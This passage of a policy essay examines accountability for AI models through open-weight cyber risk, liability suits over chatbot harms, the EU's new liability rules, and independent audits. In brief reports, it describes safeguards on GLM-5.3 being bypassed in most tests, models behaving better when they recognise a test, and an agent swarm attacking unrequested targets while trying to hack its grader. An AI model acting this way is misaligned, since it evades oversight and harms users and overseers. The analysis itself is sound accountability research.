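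On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.AI had trained the model to find such flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use it under controlled conditions. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was, to the best of their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

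Z.AI said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these three protections, only the training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring protect Z.AI's own service, but someone who downloads the model can run it without either.

Two assessments followed in September. In the first, on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found the previous version about as good at such tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February, and had reported "mixed" results on safeguards and security.

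Anthropic published the second, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The company concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it accepted that defenders can benefit too.

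Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also inherently favours closed models, since Anthropic can surround Claude with filters that nobody can remove, while GLM-5.3 has to rely on safeguards built into its weights. But that is a real difference between the two kinds of release, and even the lowest failure rate, 64%, is poor for a model that its developer considered dangerous enough to delay.

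It is less clear how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Z.AI reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5's score. But finding a known flaw is only part of an attack. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is consistent with this.

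The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of the marginal risk of releasing weights. About five months before GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced a model with similar skills, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Keeping that model closed gave them some months to make repairs before attackers could download anything comparable. But attackers weren't helpless before GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models.

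How this affects an ordinary person depends mostly on the companies that hold their data. An attacker could use GLM-5.3 to look for a way into a pharmacy chain's customer records. The chain could use the same model to find and close the gap first, but its customers can't influence who is quicker.

In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This directly affects the model's users, who may, for example, need an AI agent to draft an email without sending it.

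### Staged release and stricter thresholds

Because releasing weights is irreversible, most proposed remedies apply before release. A developer that releases a model in stages might first give it to outside testers, then offer it as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can fix or withdraw the model for everyone.

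Staged release could help ordinary users as much as it helps guard against attackers, which is the usual argument for it. The flattery in GPT-4o came to light within days of the update's public release. If a developer offered a model only as a hosted service for the first few weeks, it could find faults like this while it can still correct them everywhere. Giving security partners two weeks with the model, as happened with GLM-5.3, is less useful for this purpose because security experts are unlikely to ask everyday questions, such as ones about cough syrup.

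Staged release makes users and small companies wait longer and lets the developer decide who gets early access. It can also become permanent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

A second remedy is to set a lower limit on how dangerous a model can be if its weights are to be published. Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI explain why in the framework the two organisations published in November 2026. A closed developer can tolerate a somewhat dangerous ability because filters and monitoring reduce the risk. An open developer can't count on either, so its limit should be lower. Testers should also measure what a well-resourced group could make the model do by modifying it, rather than how it behaves as released.

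The framework asks developers to weigh four things: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society can withstand the damage. If the first three outweigh society's resilience, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer then places it in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and follow-up.
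- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release, access for approved users, or a hosted service while assessment continues.
- **Red:** the risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones release.

The framework is a sensible way to think about an irreversible decision, and it commits Z.AI in writing to the principle that some models should stay unpublished. But it gives no number or formula for combining the four considerations, so two developers could apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions. It also has no enforcement, and laws that require testing are separate from it.

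The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and the staged release was better than an immediate one. But it also says that the remaining risk of an open-weight model depends largely on whether its safety training lasts. By that standard, Anthropic's results count against Z.AI's release. If simple techniques can defeat the model's safeguards, the two-week delay gave defenders a short head start, but the model was poorly protected once its weights were public.

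The red lines also concern large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and mass manipulation. A model that often gave slightly wrong advice about medicines could easily be classed in the green zone. The framework discusses accidental faults and their spread through derived models, but it relies mainly on better documentation and monitoring to address them, and these protect the chain's customers only if the chain acts on them.

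### Defenders and bans

Restricting open models would also take a useful tool away from the people who protect users. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a security incident because closed providers' filters had blocked its investigation. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that defenders respond faster when they can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. But they see a net benefit only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the same models. A large company may manage that, but a small clinic with old software and no security staff may not, and its patients would suffer.

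A registration scheme like OpenAI's or Anthropic's could serve many defenders without giving attackers the weights. It works less well for a small organisation in a country where the provider doesn't operate, or for anyone who hasn't registered and needs access during an attack.

Bans also can't reach copies that already exist. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into export bans and compulsory guardrails and more into securing public and private computer systems.

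This argument is convincing for models that are already public, because a ban would mainly affect ordinary users. If the United States banned GLM-5.3, American hosts would stop offering it and law-abiding companies would stop building on it. Their customers might lose a cheap app, while criminals would keep their copies or download new ones from abroad.

The argument is weaker for models that nobody has published yet. Attackers can't download weights that a company keeps on its own machines, and only a few developers can train a model near the frontier. If all of them held back a dangerous model for six months, companies would have that time to fix their software. But the delay works only if they all take part. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and no common standard prevents it. An American rule on publication,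 for example, would not have stopped Z.AI from releasing GLM-5.3 in China.

Acting through the platforms that distribute models is a narrower measure than a ban. Hugging Face can remove a model that someone has modified to make abusive images and leave the original available to everyone else. Removal wouldn't stop a determined person with a copy, but it would make the modified model harder to find, and the pharmacy chain's app would keep working. Platforms must first identify such models, and they find this difficult. Tse and colleagues note that people often upload modified versions without the original's restrictions on use.

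## Who must compensate a user harmed by a model

Removing a model from a platform may protect future users, but it does not compensate those already harmed. Liability law decides who must compensate them. It also fits Bovens's definition of accountability well, because a court can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The sceptic's boldest premise is that nobody has to answer for harm done with an open model. Whether this is true depends largely on who was running the model.

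Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen for a sore back. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the chatbot tells him it's fine. A week later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. His treatment and lost wages come to $40,000.

The man is invented, but people have brought similar claims. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, and that she went from 400 milligrams a day to none (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).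 When EconoTimes reported on the suit, no court had yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death (*Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

### What the injured man has to prove

American law differs from state to state, but someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the company owed him reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been.
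- **Cause:** he would not have been hurt if it had taken proper care, and the harm was a foreseeable result.
- **Damage:** he suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of breach as an inequality in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose the pharmacy chain's app answers ten million questions a year, and one answer in a million injures somebody at an average cost of $40,000. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. If the chain could prevent half of these injuries by spending $100,000 to check answers against a database of drug interactions, it would avoid $200,000 in losses, and failing to check looks negligent. Courts rarely make this calculation so explicitly, and the man would need the chain's own figures to make it.

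The injured user can bring a product liability claim without proving carelessness, but he must show that a defect in the product's design or warnings injured him while he was using it in a foreseeable way. In many states he must also show that a safer design was feasible, and the missing database check would help him do that.

A harmed user first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, and that the complaint is about the product rather than the information in it. In 1991, two mushroom pickers who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* lost their case against its publisher. An American appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. A chatbot company is in a weaker position than that publisher because it built the system that composed the advice, while the publisher had only printed what somebody else wrote.

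### What a court can uncover and order

A lawsuit gives a user powers that openness does not. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The man's lawyers could ask for the system prompt, the filter settings, the company's tests on medical questions and any emails in which staff warned about the results, none of which comes with published weights. Altman's email about discouraging rival open releases became public through a lawsuit, and in a copyright case a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

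If the man wins, the court can make the company pay for his hospital bills, lost wages and pain. American courts can add punitive damages if the company behaved outrageously. They can also order it to change its practices. Fortune (2025) reported on a suit over a killing in Connecticut, brought for damages and for an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT.

Courts can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Within about a week a California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge could give the same order to a company that hosts an open-weight model, but it would not stop the man from running the model at home.

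### The same injury under three arrangements

The man's prospects depend on how the question about warfarin reached a model.

| Who ran the model | Whom he can sue | Where the evidence is | Likely defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as a closed chatbot | The developer | Almost all of it with the developer | The chatbot is a service; it gave warnings; something else caused the bleeding |
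| A pharmacy chain, on an open-weight model | The chain, and perhaps the host, the developer and anyone who altered the model | Weights in public; logs and system prompt with the chain; test records with the developer | Another company caused the fault; the developer's licence excludes liability |
| The man himself | The developer, or whoever made the version he downloaded | Weights and conversation on his computer; test records with the developer | He accepted the licence; he chose the settings; the developer owed him no duty |

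A user harmed by a closed chatbot's medical advice knows whom to sue, and a large developer can afford to pay. Its lawyers will probably point to a notice telling users to check medical advice with a doctor. The notice may help the company, but less so if the chatbot answered a specific question without expressing any doubt. The terms of service may also require private arbitration, which has no jury and usually allows much less discovery.

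A user who sues may have trouble showing that the fault was more than a single bad answer. The transcript proves what the chatbot told the user, but the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of the trial. In that case, the user's expert can rerun the question only if the developer kept a copy of the original model and the court orders access.

If a pharmacy chain's app gives a customer harmful advice, the chain is the obvious defendant, because it offered the advice under its own name and pharmacies already owe their customers care over medicines. Blaming the machine is unlikely to work. Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars,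 including interest and fees. The passenger didn't need to find out who had trained the model. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The developer is harder to hold liable. Most open-weight models come with a licence that disclaims responsibility. DeepSeek, for instance, released R1 under the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is" and excludes the developer's liability for any claim. But a licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever takes the model, in this case the chain. The man never agreed to it, so it shouldn't defeat his own claim for an injury. It can, however, stop the chain from recovering the $40,000 from the developer afterwards, which gives the chain a strong reason to test the model before relying on it.

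The developer has better defences available than the licence. It can argue that it published a general-purpose component and took no part in designing a medical app. American courts usually hold a component's maker liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. The developer can also blame the harm on the chain's fine-tuning.

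With published weights, an expert can check that last argument. The expert could ask the original model and the chain's version the man's question a thousand times each. If the original gives the dangerous answer five times and the chain's version gives it 80 times, the chain's changes are probably to blame. If both give it 80 times, the fault was already in the original model. Running each version with and without the chain's system prompt would show how much the prompt contributed. So openness can help an injured user in court if someone can first make the chain hand over its version and its prompt.

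The sceptic's premise is nearly right when the man runs the model at home. He has excellent evidence, since the exact model and perhaps the conversation are on his computer, but there is no deployer to sue. He accepted the licence himself, although a court might refuse to enforce its disclaimer against a person with a physical injury. The developer will say that he picked a heavily compressed version and ignored the documentation. If he downloaded a version that a stranger had fine-tuned, he may be unable to find out the stranger's name.

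### The suits over users' deaths

The court cases that have tested closed chatbots furthest concern suicides. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died after becoming attached to one of the app's characters. She alleged that the app's design was dangerous for children and had contributed to his death.

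In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would provide a remedy, so the ruling didn't establish what caused the death. Conway declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let the claim against Google continue on the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused a death.

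This ruling would only partly help the man with the bleeding stomach. His complaint is about what the chatbot told him, which is closer to the mushroom book case than to Garcia's. He would do better to argue that the design was at fault because the developer let the chatbot answer questions about drug interactions without a check or a warning. A developer of open weights might escape a claim like the one against Google, because a company that only publishes a model, and never works with the businesses using it, has taken no part in integrating it into anything.

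Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Fortune reported in August 2025 that they allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but didn't end them. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

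Other families filed similar suits, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted a request to group 12 cases together. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. Coordination avoids repeated work and contradictory rulings, but the order also paused the cases, so nobody could argue about whether the claims were legally sound until a new judge took over.

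By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this was a design defect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families on 1 December as still learning whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible. In another procedural ruling, a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over two deaths merely because similar cases were under way in state courts, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported.

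The most similar cases to reach a verdict involve social media. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts suggest that juries will sometimes blame a digital product for a child's suffering, but they don't establish whether a chatbot caused any particular death.

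Lawsuits can protect other users before a court rules. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month.

States can also sue, without relying on one injured person's case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A state can pay for its own lawyers and can challenge a pattern of misleading claims without proving that one answer caused one injury. But penalties often go to the state, so the man might still have to bring his own case to get his $40,000.

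### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will give European users a clearer claim. It counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. A company therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot is an online service. Users can claim for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving that anyone was careless. Contract terms can't remove this liability, whether they appear in a chatbot's terms of service or in an open-weight licence.

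The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. This is a large change because many European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery.

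Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes pure information, such as the contents of an e-book. A claimant would argue that a chatbot is software whose function is to answer questions, so dangerous answers are a failure of the software, and this seems the better argument.

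The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside commercial activity. Legislators didn't want to discourage research and volunteer work, and a volunteer who earns nothing from a program can hardly insure against everything strangers do with it. This exclusion is separate from the lighter duties that the EU's AI Act sets for some open-source models.

The exclusion is much narrower than it sounds, because it doesn't protect a company that builds such software into a commercial product. Under the directive's preamble, an injured person can hold that company liable for a defect in the free component, but can't hold the component's non-commercial developer liable. If a university released the model and a pharmacy chain built an app on it, the chain would have to compensate a customer harmed by the university's mistake. That protects the customer well,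 as long as the chain can pay.

Developers that are businesses may not qualify for the exclusion. Giving a product away doesn't make the activity non-commercial, and a company may publish weights to win customers for its paid service. It's also uncertain whether weights alone count as free and open-source software, because the preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Kimi K3's licence fits that description poorly because it sets extra conditions for large businesses. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the developer and the chain can both be liable, and the customer can claim full compensation from either.

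A deployer that substantially changes a model and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, but it can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it didn't change. This is often easy to show with conventional software. But fine-tuning may slightly change billions of a model's parameters, so the deployer would need something like the comparison of the two versions described above.

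If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets the user sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. This works less well for a file downloaded directly from a foreign developer than for a car, because there may be no importer. Someone in Lyon who runs a Chinese model at home could have a good claim but nobody in Europe to sue.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December, so companies can argue that the old law covers any model they released earlier. Users who must instead sue for negligence get no similar help with proof, because the European Commission abandoned its separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

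### Whether open developers deserve special treatment

Atkinson is a legal scholar who used to be in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer of open models. He thinks openness shouldn't excuse a developer from liability for negligence, copyright infringement or any other wrong that the maker of a closed model would be liable for. He would allow one narrow safe harbour, a legal protection for developers who meet certain conditions. The developer would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose was scientific research. It would have to limit its releases to non-commercial use, with the same terms applying to later versions, and give access only to verified researchers at non-profit institutions.

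Under Atkinson's rule, a commercial developer couldn't defend itself against the man on warfarin by pointing out that its model was open, but he would still have to prove that the developer owed him a duty and was careless. The safe harbour would rarely hurt him, because a pharmacy chain couldn't lawfully use a model released on those terms. But ordinary open-weight releases would get no protection, and a small non-profit that wanted anyone to be able to use its model might decide that the risk of a lawsuit was too great.

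The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different safe harbour. Leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft of their models. Under the proposal, developers that claimed this protection would, in return, commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

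The "safe harbour" would protect companies from claims that they are cooperating unlawfully, not from claims by injured users, so the man's claim against a developer would be as strong as before. He might benefit indirectly, because the evaluations could produce useful evidence, although tests for large-scale dangers may include few questions about ibuprofen. Also, if more pharmacy apps ran on American models, more injured Americans could sue the developer in their own courts.

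Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to the harm. Model developers control training, testing and release, product builders control what a system can access and whether a person must approve its actions, and users control whether they deliberately misuse the system. He compares this to American rules on drunk driving. States set alcohol limits for drivers and require bars to hold revocable licences, and in many states a bar that served a visibly drunk customer can also be liable for harm the customer then causes.

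This principle gives sensible answers for the pharmacy app. The chain chose to offer advice about medicines, wrote the system prompt and decided against a database check, so it should be liable for the injury. If the developer had advertised the model as reliable on drug interactions without testing it, the developer should be liable too. The man did not misuse the app. When he runs the model at home, the developer is still responsible under the principle for its own testing and release decisions, so the fact that the download was free would not be a complete excuse.

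But control is harder to divide than Buytaert's examples suggest, and he accepts that open weights make it harder to tell who is responsible. Nobel and colleagues point out that companies building on an open-weight model have limited means of repairing its flaws and may have to ask the original developer for help. The chain controls whether to use the model, but it may have little control over what causes the model's errors about warfarin. A court would have to decide whether choosing a component you can't properly repair counts as control over its faults. It probably should, both to protect the customer and because the chain could have tested the model or left that feature out.

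Dividing responsibility fairly can also leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the chain 40%, and the developer is a foreign company that ignores the judgment. If each defendant owes only its own share, the man receives $16,000 of his $40,000. If either must pay the whole sum, he receives $40,000 from the chain, which must then pursue the developer for its share. An injured user has more to gain from this second rule than from a precise division of blame. The EU's directive uses the second rule, while American states differ on which rule they apply.

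### Why a good claim may still fail

The Raines filed their case more than 15 months ago, and the basic question of whether ChatGPT is a product is still in dispute. They at least have experienced lawyers and a case that attracts national attention. The man with a $40,000 loss may not find a lawyer at all. American injury lawyers often work for about a third of the award and nothing if they lose. If his chance of winning is 40%, the expected fee is

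0.4 × $40,000 × ⅓ ≈ $5,300

That wouldn't pay for a medical expert, let alone someone who can test a language model. Suing is also unpleasant. OpenAI, for example, asked the Raines for footage of their son's memorial services and a list of attendees. Small-claims courts and tribunals are quicker and cheaper, as the Air Canada passenger found, but they handle modest sums and are poorly suited to deciding what caused a haemorrhage.

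Proving the cause would be difficult even with a generous budget. People on warfarin sometimes bleed without taking ibuprofen. When a doctor can't tell directly what caused a patient's injury, lawyers often turn to statistics:

probability that the exposure was the cause = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Relative risk is how many times more common the injury is among people with the exposure than among people without it. If adding ibuprofen tripled the risk of a bleed, the probability that it caused his bleed would be two thirds, which is enough for a civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not. If it raised the risk by only half, the probability would be one third and he would probably lose. So would everyone else in his position, even though the combination had caused a third of their injuries. He must also show that he took the ibuprofen because of the chatbot,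 and the company will argue that he would have bought it anyway, since he could do so without asking anyone.

The same arithmetic makes liability a weaker deterrent. A company whose model gives many slightly harmful answers, each hard to link to an injury, may pay less than one whose model causes one dramatic death. Subtle errors about medicines are therefore less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a transcript that would shock a jury.

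Even if he wins, he can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. A start-up that built a health app on a free model may have no insurance and close after the first claim. A large pharmacy chain, OpenAI or Google is more likely to be able to pay. Even a rich foreign developer can be out of reach. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where courts have enforced few American judgments. Unless the developer has money or customers in the United States, the man would have to sue it in China or give up. People who use a closed Chinese chatbot have the same problem, but users of an open-weight model can often sue a local company that built a product on it.

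## Testing, audits and required disclosure

A good test might have caught the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen before anyone relied on it, whereas a lawsuit can only follow an injury. The developer's own staff are the obvious people to run such tests and can examine anything they like, but they also decide what to tell the public. Amodei conceded in September 2026 that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

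Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI don't depend on developers for money, and they can test any model that people can download. They usually need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. They concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, so they are unlikely to test how a model answers everyday questions, such as one about ibuprofen. An audit goes further than an ordinary test because someone independent of the developer checks the model or the company against a stated standard.

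### How an audit works

Before an auditor can assess the chatbot that gave the man on warfarin bad advice, someone must write the standard it has to meet. The standard might require the chatbot to warn about a dangerous combination in at least 99.9% of questions about 500 listed pairs of medicines. Without a figure like this, two auditors could read the same answers and reach opposite verdicts.

AI developers mostly write their own standards and can change them. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* criticises Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Even if that is a good reason, an auditor who checks a company against its own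 policy could pass conduct in March that would have failed in January.

For the question about medicines, the auditor then needs access to several things that published weights don't include: the chatbot with its real system prompt and filters, a sample of real conversations with the names removed, the results of earlier tests, and staff who can answer questions.

Even testing the finished product may not be enough. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo therefore recommends embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly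 an employee's access. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do this work itself. But the argument is sound, because only someone inside could find out, for example, that staff knew about the warfarin answer and put off fixing it.

The developer usually pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution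 limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much was due to payment alone. Auditors of AI models also have to assess risks such as dangerous advice, which is harder to measure than pollution.

The AI industry has no common pool of money for independent evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses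 deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI looking safe enough to deploy.

A developer may also limit what an outside evaluator can publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to describe how far its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore have to trust METR about that material, but METR saw it, so this is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

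Finally, a company that falls short must face consequences. The Just Security article is by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta pays for the board and chose many of its first members, but it must obey the board's decisions in individual cases. The board's broader recommendations aren't binding. No AI auditor has comparable power over a chatbot's answers.

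Requiring audits by law doesn't ensure that they happen. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, so a job applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

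### When the company must agree

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much an outside review can depend on the company under review. Ball describes a swarm attacking targets that nobody had asked it to attack and trying to hack the program that graded its performance. OpenAI was right to commission an outside review afterward, but a company that commissions a review can choose the reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees and decide how much to publish. People with Hugging Face accounts had no say in any of this. If OpenAI had refused a review, they would have needed a regulator or a court to force one.

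OpenAI's later agreements have the same weakness. On 16 November it arranged for four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to begin work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Anthropic had begun giving METR that level of access in October. What evaluators can learn about each company therefore depends largely on how much it chooses to show them.

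### The European Union's AI Act

A law can remove the need for consent, and the EU's AI Act partly does. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must:

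- keep technical documentation to show regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two of these duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. Many open-weight models don't qualify. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or add restrictions above a certain number of users, and generally exclude models that the developer charges for.

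This exemption disadvantages the pharmacy chain's customers, because a chain that builds on an exempt model has no right under the Act to learn what the developer knows about the model's limits. The chain can test the model itself, but it can't tell from the weights which tests the developer ran or which ones the model failed.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

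training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments in the training data

A model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time, like Kimi K3, crosses the threshold after training on about 16 trillion fragments. One that uses 40 billion, like GLM-5, crosses it after about 42 trillion. Developers now train leading models on tens of trillions of fragments, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, while GLM-5 could be below it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

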